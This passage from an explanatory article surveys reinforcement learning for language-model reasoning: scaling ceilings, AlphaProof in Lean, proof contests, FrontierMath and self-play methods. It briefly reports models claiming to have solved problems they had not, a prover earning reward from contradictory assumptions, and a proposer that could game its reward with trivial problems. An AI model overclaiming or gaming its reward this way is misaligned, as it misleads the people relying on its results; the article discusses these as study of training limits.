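They could raise the ceiling, though. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer reasoning also raised it. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and passed the small model's final result with a sixth of the RL computation. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) adds training data and verifier quality to the factors that can change the ceiling.

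Later work raises doubts about whether researchers can identify the ceiling from short runs. Shen and colleagues point out that a run has to be long enough to show the curve flattening. Over a shorter range, a straight line fits a plot of performance against the logarithm of computation about as well. On such a line, each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of percentage points.

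Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to each of two training runs, and both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs until each had used nearly twice as much computation. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened out as the S-shaped curve predicted. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta has also reported straight-line gains for its model Muse Spark. But a straight line can't continue forever on a fixed test, because no score can exceed 100%.

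These ceilings therefore don't show that RL on language models must stop at a particular level of ability. Each applies to one model, one method and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues, for example, trained repeatedly on the same 52,000 or so problems. As a model learns to solve such problems, fewer of them remain useful for training. Further progress would require harder problems, perhaps ones the model generates itself.

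The curves show that a developer can't simply leave a model to practise and expect steady improvement without limit. Even on the straight line, if a tenfold increase in computation takes a model from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% takes another tenfold increase. Starting with a better model helps, but that usually means more pretraining. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that more pretraining led to higher scores after RL and faster improvement during it. As the total computation for their smallest model in this comparison grew, the best share to use for RL rose from 5% to 32%, which still left most of it for learning from human games.

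## Formal mathematics, where a proof checker decides who wins

Tree search over ordinary text is difficult because different sentences can express the same idea and half an answer is hard to judge. Formal mathematics largely avoids both problems. In a formal language such as Lean, each step of a proof is exact enough for a computer to work out what it achieves and what is left to prove, which gives mathematics something close to the exact rules of Go. Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for checking software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

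### Proof steps as moves

Here is a small theorem in Lean with a two-line proof:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  simp [h]
```

The first line states that for any two claims P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. Each of the next two lines is a *tactic*, a small program that changes the state of the proof:

| Move | Known | Left to prove |
|---|---|---|
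| (start) | nothing | for all P and Q, if P ∧ Q then Q ∧ P |
| `intro P Q h` | h: P ∧ Q | Q ∧ P |
| `simp [h]` | h: P ∧ Q | nothing |

The first tactic names the two claims and calls the assumption h. The second uses h to simplify the goal until nothing remains. After the first move, Lean would reject `exact h` as illegal because h has the two claims in the wrong order. The tactic `constructor` would be legal and would split the goal into two smaller ones, Q and P, which the player would both have to prove.

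When no goals remain, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the whole proof against basic logical axioms. The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

A single move in a formal proof can do far more than placing a stone in Go. One problem at the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, was to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)·aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1 for positive numbers a, b, c and d in descending order that add up to 1. The supplement by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues shows that AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, needed only two tactics. One applied a known inequality between two kinds of average, and the other passed the remaining algebra to an automatic procedure, with some hints. Both relied on Mathlib, the library of definitions, theorems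 and tactics built by Lean's users.

OpenAI compared formal mathematics with games when it built an earlier Lean prover, because both have an automatic test of success. *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* reports that after eight rounds of expert iteration, the prover solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems. The previous best was 29.3%.

The win signal is less complete than in Go, though. Every game that AlphaGo Zero finished had a winner, but a proof search can run out of time, which leaves it unclear whether the statement is false or the search was too short.

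### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes how AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero to Lean. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters and, like AlphaZero's, produces both a policy and a value. The policy generates possible tactics as text, and the value estimates how many more tactics the proof will need.

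AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score better. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the longest branch counts. For example, if one part needs three more tactics and the other needs eight, the value is −8 instead of −11. This rule encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

The search picks moves with nearly the same formula as AlphaGo Zero's, after converting the value V into a number between 0 and 1:

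Q = γ^(−V − 1)

With γ = 0.99, Q is 1 for a position one tactic from the end, about 0.90 for a position 11 tactics away, and about 0.37 for a position 101 tactics away.

AlphaProof can't try every possible tactic, so it draws six from the policy at each new position and adds more at positions it visits often. Lean runs each tactic, and the search discards those that fail. If two tactics lead to the same state, the search merges them, which a search over ordinary text can't reliably do. When a goal splits into several parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, since the whole proof fails if any part does.

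AlphaProof also relies much less on move probabilities than AlphaZero did. It raises them to the power of 1/200, so a tactic with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.997 and one with a probability of 0.0005 still gets 0.963. The policy therefore influences the search mainly through which tactics it proposes.

AlphaZero had to choose a move and wait for its opponent's reply. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it never commits to a step. It keeps expanding one search tree until it finds a proof or reaches its search limit.

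### Training, and where the problems came from

DeepMind trained AlphaProof's network by imitation before AlphaProof began to practise. It first trained the network to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, going through them roughly 50 times. It then trained the network on 300,000 steps from Mathlib's human-written proofs.

AlphaProof needed many different theorems to practise on. AlphaZero could start every game from the same position because its opponent's moves led to new ones, but a prover that always starts from the same theorem only proves that theorem. People had written far too few problems in Lean, so DeepMind trained a Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, a task called autoformalisation. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand as examples. The model then translated problems that already had a correct Lean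 version, and AlphaProof tried to prove the two versions equivalent. The successful translations became new training examples, eventually about 70,000.

With this method, DeepMind turned about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them different translations of the same problem. The translation used about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof's main RL training used.

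The translations contained many errors. Shortly before the 2024 IMO, the model correctly translated 60% of 50 representative IMO problems on a single attempt, but only a third of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements. These errors matter surprisingly little for AlphaProof's practice, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that it can try to prove or disprove.

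During RL, a program called the matchmaker chose statements and randomly assigned AlphaProof to either prove or disprove each one. It gave the most weight to statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. Statements that AlphaProof kept failing to solve got a tenth of that weight, and those it had mastered got a thousandth. This weighting roughly replaces the equally strong opponent in self-play, but only while the collection still contains statements of the right difficulty.

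AlphaProof learned from its successful proofs and disproofs and discarded failed attempts. In this respect it is closer to expert iteration for language models than to AlphaGo Zero, whose network learned from the search at every position of every game. A tenth of AlphaProof's training examples still came from human proofs in Mathlib.

Silver and Sutton's figures for AlphaProof, 100,000 human proofs and 100 million generated ones, differ from those of Hubert and colleagues, who count other things. Hubert and colleagues' 300,000 examples are single proof steps, which could plausibly come from about 100,000 proofs. Their 80 million are statements to prove, some of which were false or remained undecided, and they give no total number of proofs. Silver and Sutton may have rounded up the 80 million, or they may have included repeated proofs, since AlphaProof often returned to a statement after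 proving it. Either way, practice began with about a million problems that already existed in ordinary language, so Silver and Sutton's comparison understates the human contribution.

### Learning during the exam

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after it receives the problem. A Gemini model writes variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and potentially useful intermediate results. It then uses the most promising variants as examples for writing more, over up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof trains on these and the original problem, using the same RL loop as before. The *Nature* paper calls this test-time RL.

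A student might do the same thing on a smaller scale by trying a problem for small numbers first. AlphaProof has the advantage that Lean can check every practice proof without a teacher. But the method takes a lot of computation, and what the network learns is specialised for one problem or a small group of them.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training before the 2024 IMO problems came out. Experts then translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, took the geometry problem. The results were as follows:

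| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | – | – | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | – | – | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |

The total of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the problem selection committee, gave full marks for all four solutions. Only five human contestants solved Problem 6. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Under those limits, only the geometry solution would have counted.

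The hand translation probably mattered less than the extra time, at least for the problems AlphaProof solved. In a side experiment, DeepMind's translation model produced correct versions of Problems 1, 2 and 6. Problem 5 was so awkward to express in Lean that the experts failed to translate it on the first day.

Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For each of these, a public Gemini model, an ordinary language model, suggested 500 possible answers, and AlphaProof handled the proofs. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

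AlphaGeometry 2 is weaker evidence for the self-play analogy, because neither it nor its predecessor, AlphaGeometry, learned through AlphaZero's cycle of search and improvement. It combines a language model, which suggests extra points and lines for a diagram, with a program that deduces their consequences. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) explains that AlphaGeometry learned from millions of theorems and proofs generated by a program. AlphaGeometry 2 used about ten times as much synthetic data. Both systems show that useful training material need not come from people.

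### What each part contributed

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on 258 older IMO problems outside geometry and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

| System | Computation per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview (2025) | not given | 80.7 | – | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | not given | 88.9 | – | 5.3 |
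| AlphaProof, search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| AlphaProof, search only | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| AlphaProof with test-time RL | 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| AlphaProof with test-time RL | 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The miniF2F scores aren't strictly comparable, because DeepMind used a corrected version of the problems.

RL's biggest effect on AlphaProof was to reduce how much search it needed. After training, it solved about 30% of the older IMO problems with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. As in Go, the network had learned much of what it had found through search.

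Giving the trained system 360 times as much computation for search raised its IMO and Putnam scores by 10 to 12 points. Test-time RL added another 15 to 17 points but used a thousand times as much computation as the longer search, so the table doesn't show how much of that gain came from learning rather than from the extra computation.

With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. The translation model also performed worst in combinatorics. Poor translations may have given AlphaProof less suitable practice, though the experiments don't test this explanation.

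The paper acknowledges that few academic groups could afford such training and that spending days on one problem is too slow. It also stresses that competition problems draw on a fixed set of ideas, while researchers often have to invent new ones. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard made a similar objection in July 2024 in Eric Wieser's *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion among Lean users. He pointed out that IMO problems need only a small, well-defined set of techniques and never require calculus or group theory.

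### Provers since AlphaProof

By 30 September 2026, five provers had reported solving all 672 Putnam problems in PutnamBench, the public collection from which DeepMind took its test. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists them from the benchmark's leaderboard as Aleph Prover, Humanfia, Midas Prover and systems from NEAR AI and Forall. The entries differ in how they handle problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. Published solutions to past Putnam problems may have been in a language model's pretraining data, though writing a complete proof that Lean accepts takes more than remembering the answer.

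Free models have improved too. The French company Mistral reports that Leanstral 1.5, which it trained partly with RL, solves all of miniF2F and 587 of the PutnamBench problems. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*, the model scores 87% on a set of master's-level algebra problems but only 34% on a doctoral-level set.

In many newer systems, a language model writes a whole Lean file, reads the error messages and makes corrections, whereas AlphaProof chose one tactic at a time. *LEVER* (October 2026) instructs its model to look for existing theorems in Mathlib and to introduce helper theorems where the proof needs them. It still searches over ways to divide a problem, but the pieces are much larger than AlphaProof's single tactics. Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had already mixed explanations in ordinary language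 with Lean code. The exact win condition has thus lasted better than AlphaZero's particular method of search.

Such systems can also translate research papers into Lean. *LeanMarathon* (June 2026) describes a system that did this for two papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, proving all seven target theorems in about 27,000 lines of code. Its input included the papers and a separate file with the exact statements to prove, so it had much more help than a prover facing an open problem. Provers have also proved new theorems. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents a proof found by Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic.

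In one case, Aristotle corrected a proof while translating it into Lean. ChatGPT had drafted an argument that matched objects with pairs of other objects, but the proof failed because two different objects could be matched with the same pair. The researchers noticed the error only after Aristotle had finished the Lean version. When they translated that version back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty matching with one that worked. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) uses Aristotle's version.

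### Where the likeness to a game ends

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 3 and less than 2. No such number exists, so every claim about it follows, and a prover can earn its reward without solving the intended problem. DeepMind found such contradictory assumptions, as well as false statements, in the miniF2F benchmark.

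Someone therefore has to check the translation for a benchmark or a practical application. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a general coding model wrote a formal version of the main parts of a new proof, and the researchers checked by hand that it had the right meaning. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, passed Lean's checks, but mathematicians dispute whether it answers the original question, as Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports.

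This problem is smaller when a trusted formal statement exists. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published about 17 million lines of Lean code as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Lean users ran several proof checkers and used two independent tools to confirm that the proof's final statement matched Mathlib's standard definition, according to ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か 167年来の超難問、数学史を揺るがす可能性*. This comparison isn't possible for a concept that nobody has defined in Lean.

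A game can't start until the problem is stated formally, and gaps in the library can prevent that. When DeepMind built AlphaProof, Mathlib lacked so much of Olympiad geometry that many of the problems were impractical to state, so Problem 4 went to another system. Buzzard said in 2024 that even the statements of interesting theorems in his field were far beyond Lean.

AI systems are now helping to fill these gaps. The start-up AxiomMath says its agents have translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,650 pages centred on algebraic geometry, into 16 million lines of Lean (reported in UA.News, *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*). Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Superinteressante that Buzzard laughed in April when asked whether AI would help with his five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Months later, de Moura says, an AI did the work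 in 11 days. So missing definitions are a less lasting obstacle than they seemed in 2024, although each new field still needs the right ones.

Lean also can't check whether a proof is illuminating. In Wieser's discussion, the mathematician Floris van Doorn noticed that AlphaProof's solution to Problem 2 of the 2024 IMO began with a pointless induction on the number 12. The reward favours proofs with few tactics, but a short proof may still be unreadable. Kim Morrison, another participant, thought the strange style suggested that AlphaProof had learned more from playing "against Lean" than from human proofs. Morrison argued that even an incomprehensible proof could help a researcher by confirming that an intermediate result is true. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* cites critics who say mathematics is also about understanding why a theorem holds.

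The checker also can't judge which theorems are worth proving. Every win in Go counts equally because winning is the purpose of the game, but a prover could verify that 1 + 1 = 2, then that 2 + 2 = 4, and continue forever without discovering anything of interest. AlphaProof avoided this because its practice problems came from mathematics that people had already thought worth setting. A model that sets its own theorems needs another way to choose them.

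## Competition mathematics in ordinary language

Lean can check a proof only after someone has written it in Lean, and mathematicians write nearly everything in ordinary language mixed with symbols. Developers therefore often use a weaker check, which compares the model's final answer with a known one and ignores its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned mathematics this way.

### Rewarding the final answer

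The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked place, usually a box. A program compares that answer with the answer key, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. This check takes almost no compute. Many textbook and contest problems come with answers, and nobody has to translate them into Lean.

However, a wrong argument can lead to a right answer. Suppose the problem is to mark five points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line and find the largest number of regions the lines can create inside the circle. A model might notice that two points give 2 regions, three give 4 and four give 8, conclude that each new point doubles the number, and answer 16. The answer is correct, but the rule is false, because six points give at most 31 regions, not 32. Under GRPO, this attempt gets the same advantage as one that counts the regions properly, so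 training reinforces the false rule too.

Over many problems, bad methods earn less reward. The doubling rule, for example, earns nothing on the version with six points. If a sound method solves 90% of such problems and guessing from small cases solves 40%, training will favour the sound method, provided the model sometimes uses it. This effect is weaker when answers are easy to guess. Blind guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, but it almost never works on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A problem that begins "Prove that" has no final answer to compare, so this check can't reward a correct proof.

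AlphaZero's reward also depended only on how the game ended, but winning is the whole aim in Go, even if the win is lucky. In mathematics the argument matters as well, and the answer only roughly indicates whether the argument is sound.

### From 5% to full marks

Results on the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) showed that models could be much better at finding answers than at writing proofs. The contest has six problems worth seven points each, all requiring proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on each problem four times. Four experienced olympiad competitors graded the proofs, two to each problem. The original DeepSeek-R1, despite its high AIME score, averaged 2.0 points out of 42, and six other models did no better. An updated R1 from May did best, with 12.6 points.

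Some of the mistakes seemed to come from answer-based training. Models often checked a few small cases and assumed that the pattern would continue. One problem asked for all positive whole numbers *k* with a certain property. QwQ's solution correctly found that every even number has it, but then gave 2 as the final answer on the grounds that the answer box needed a single number. The models also nearly always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

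Scores on proof contests then rose very quickly:

| Contest | System | Score | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 of 42 | Petrov and colleagues' experts |
| IMO, July 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 | IMO coordinators |
| IMO, July 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 of 42 | Three former IMO medallists |
| Putnam, December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with added software | 86% | The contest's official jury |
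| USAMO, March 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 98% | Language models, then human reviewers |
| IMO, July 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 of 42 | IMO organisers |
| IMO, July 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 | IMO organisers |

The Putnam and 2026 USAMO results come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, the same two institutions as Petrov and colleagues. The Putnam score would have placed the system among the top three human participants.

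At the 2025 IMO, models from DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that IMO coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. The organisers confirmed that the proofs were complete and correct, but did not examine the model or how DeepMind had run it. OpenAI arranged its own grading. Its researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Himalaya Times (2025), said that three former medallists had independently marked each proof.

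These gold-level scores showed less progress than they seemed to. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that both models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. The 2025 contest had no problem of similar difficulty, so it couldn't show whether general language models had caught up with AlphaProof. Models available to the public at the time scored below 40% on the same six problems, according to *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025).

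A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both claimed full marks. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved that. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu says the rules prohibited people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing among several solutions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) notes that the companies had not published enough to compare their models' size, computing power or number of attempts.

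Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported that four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, AxiomMath and Moonshot AI, had scored 42 out of 42 in his own test. This is weaker evidence because agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, as Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, an earlier Claude model gave its own USAMO proofs 59%, while human graders gave them 47%.

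### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, applies the answer check to much harder questions. Professional mathematicians write the problems, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model can reason and run Python code for up to a million tokens before it submits a short program that outputs its answer. The hardest set, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems, which can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

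QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%, GPT-5.2 Pro 31% (details in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, which works out to 40 of the 41 private problems. QbitAI reports that Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI then declared the benchmark saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best models.

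The 5% and the 97.6% come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 others. All scores rose, according to Digital Applied (2026), a technology company's blog. But these changes can explain only a small part of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. Even if the original test had marked every answer to those 19 problems wrong, a score of 5% overall would mean only about 8% on the other 31.

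The errors also show that checking answers by program can give wrong results. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch AI traced one of the errors to its grading program and had to regrade the models' answers to the affected problem. A wrong answer key lowers the score in a benchmark, but it would do more harm in training, because it would discourage correct reasoning and reward whatever mistake led to the wrong answer in the key.

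### Formal and informal routes

Unlike AlphaProof a year earlier, Gemini Deep Think worked from the official problem text and finished within the contest's time limit. Gold-level proofs therefore did not require an exact check of every step, at least while the model was writing them.

Epoch AI notes that Harmonic's system, which writes formal proofs, solved the same five problems in 2025, so the formal route hadn't become weaker. The general models' main advantages were that nobody had to translate the problems into formal language and that one model could handle every subject, including geometry. At research level, the informal route looks stronger, but the tests are very different. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 gave the right final answer to 74% of questions based on recent papers, but produced a valid Lean proof for only 17% of a separate set of research statements. Proving some of those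 statements might take thousands of lines of code, whereas a model can reach a right final answer through an incomplete argument.

It is much less clear what kind of check the models needed during training. Luong and Lockhart write that DeepMind used new RL techniques with data on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. The company also gave the model high-quality solutions and general hints for IMO problems. During an attempt, the model explored several solutions in parallel and combined them. Hassabis calls the approach "inspired by AlphaGo". Neither he nor Luong and Lockhart explain what determined whether a proof earned a reward in training. It could have been a known final answer, Lean, human graders or another model trained to grade proofs.

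OpenAI has disclosed even less about the model it used at the 2025 IMO. Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores*, a news summary, mentions general-purpose RL and extra computation while the model answers. It also claims that neither company used task-specific training, which is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's use of hints for IMO problems.

The gold-level results therefore don't show that rewarding final answers is enough to teach a model to write proofs. DeepSeek reported rewarding the original R1 for correct final answers in mathematics, and that model did very badly on the 2025 USAMO. If DeepMind's theorem-proving data included Lean proofs, an exact checker may have helped train its model, even though the model didn't use one in the contest.

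The results are still encouraging for attempts to extend the AlphaZero analogy beyond tasks that a program can check. Each company could submit only one solution per problem, and Epoch AI found it significant that the models produced five proofs without a logical gap. No program can yet reliably verify a proof in ordinary language, but mathematicians largely agree on what makes one valid. Few other fields without an automatic check have such clear standards, so success with proofs is only limited evidence that the analogy extends to business plans or essays.

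### Leaked problems and convenient ones

High scores can be misleading if the problems or their solutions were in the training data. At least three of the four best models in Petrov and colleagues' test were released after the 2025 USAMO problems were public. The IMO keeps its problems secret until the contest, so leakage is less likely to explain the official IMO results. However, the organisers didn't examine how the companies ran their models.

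FrontierMath has a more unusual risk, because OpenAI paid for it and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 private Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that it didn't have. If the model had memorised solutions, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI had, although the others may have been easier. Astra missed only one problem in the corrected set, so access to part of the set can't explain most of its score either.

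A bigger limitation is the choice of problems. Examiners already know solutions to contest problems, and a good student must be able to find and write one in about an hour and a half. FrontierMath problems can take far longer, but each still needs an answer that a program can check. Much mathematical research instead consists of finding out whether a statement is true, and proving it if it is.

*Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test of the first part. The researchers altered results from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or reported that it had no proof. GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO but passed only 38% of these tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 16%, and GPT-5.5 passed 72%. Contests only ask for proofs of true statements, so practising on their problems does little to train a model to check whether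 a statement is true. AlphaProof, by contrast, practised on a mix of proofs and disproofs.

The contrast is greatest on problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selected 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and required a proof or disproof of each in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, solved two (3%). Solving even two open problems is impressive, and the low score is partly due to the need for a full formal proof, which Tier 4 doesn't require.

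## Models that play against themselves or set their own problems

A model stops learning from a practice problem once it solves it every time, and the best models now solve nearly all the contest problems that people write. AlphaZero never ran short of practice because it played against itself. Researchers have tried to give language models the same advantage in two ways, both called self-play. In one, two copies of a model play a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the other, a proposer writes problems and a solver tries to solve them.

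### Matching the difficulty to the learner

When one network plays both sides of a game, as in AlphaZero's training, the two sides stay evenly matched however much the network improves. The rules also restrict what the players can do to each other. A chess player has to beat her opponent with legal moves, from a starting position that gives both of them a chance.

A proposer can set problems that are too hard or too easy for the solver to learn anything from. If it is rewarded when the solver fails, it can set the problem of factoring a thousand-digit number every time, and if it is rewarded when the solver succeeds, it can set 1 + 1. Researchers therefore have to design a reward that favours problems of suitable difficulty. They also need a way to establish the right answer to a new problem.

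### SPIRAL: small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models by having them play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker game with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. One network plays both sides. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move, and a program keeps track of the game. The winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, and a draw gives both 0. Training makes the winner's reasoning and moves more likely.

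The two sides don't always have equal chances. Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so winning as the first player takes less skill. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the reward for each side of each game and subtract that average from each new reward. If the first player has averaged 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

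The researchers tested the models on eight sets of questions unrelated to the games, mostly in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, improved from 34.0% to 44.5% on average, and the 8-billion-parameter version improved from 39.5% to 49.6%. Fine-tuning the smaller model to imitate 25,000 games generated by a much larger one raised its average to only 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent also helped less than self-play, because the model could learn to exploit patterns in that opponent's play.

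Some reasoning habits from the games, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values, also appeared in the models' mathematics. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points. Part of the larger gains in raw pretrained models may therefore come from teaching them to reason before they answer, which other kinds of RL also do.

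Small games also stop providing useful practice once players master them. Two perfect players draw every game of tic-tac-toe, so neither learns anything from the results. A deeper game would provide more practice, but much of what a model learned from it might be useful only in that game, just as AlphaZero's chess network couldn't play Go.

### Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Language Self-Play

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write and solve its own programming exercises. Each exercise has a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of them from the other two. For example, if the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, the model may be given the input [3, 1, 3] and have to predict the output, [1, 3]. It may instead be given the output and have to find an input that would produce it, or be given inputs and outputs and have to write the program.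 Python runs the code and checks the answer, so nobody has to supply one.

The same model acts as proposer and solver. To measure how hard a new exercise is, the solver attempts it several times. If r̄ is the share of successes, the proposer's reward is

r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise

The proposer thus gets no reward for impossible or trivial exercises. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.5 if the solver succeeds four times and 0.875 if it succeeds once. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for the hardest exercises that the solver ever manages. By Patel's formula, these are less informative than exercises solved half the time, since an attempt with a one-in-eight chance of success yields about 0.54 bits on average, compared with one bit at even odds.

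Absolute Zero improved coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. This training used only code, but the 7-billion-parameter version also gained 15.2 points in mathematics. Averaged across both subjects, the method scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier models trained through RL on human-written problems. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle describes only this stage of training, because the models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code. That earlier training affected the gains, since an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model gained only 10.9 points in mathematics from the same method.

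Python can't check most questions, so some methods don't use it. In R-Zero, also from 2025, a challenger writes questions, a solver answers them, and the two improve together. *LongZero* (2026) contrasts this with Absolute Zero, where running the code verifies the tasks. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) classifies R-Zero as "ungrounded" because the model generates both questions and answers. If the model is confidently wrong, nothing outside it can correct the mistake. The method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs* therefore shows the challenger a few human-written examples and adds human problems to the solver's practice.

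In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), Kuba, Gu and colleagues apply the idea to following instructions. They treat a model's ability as its performance in a competitive game and have the model play against itself. They report that this improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on difficult tasks more than methods that use training data did. Success is harder to establish here than in Absolute Zero, because a request such as "write a polite refusal" has no single right reply for a program to check against.

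### Proposer collapse

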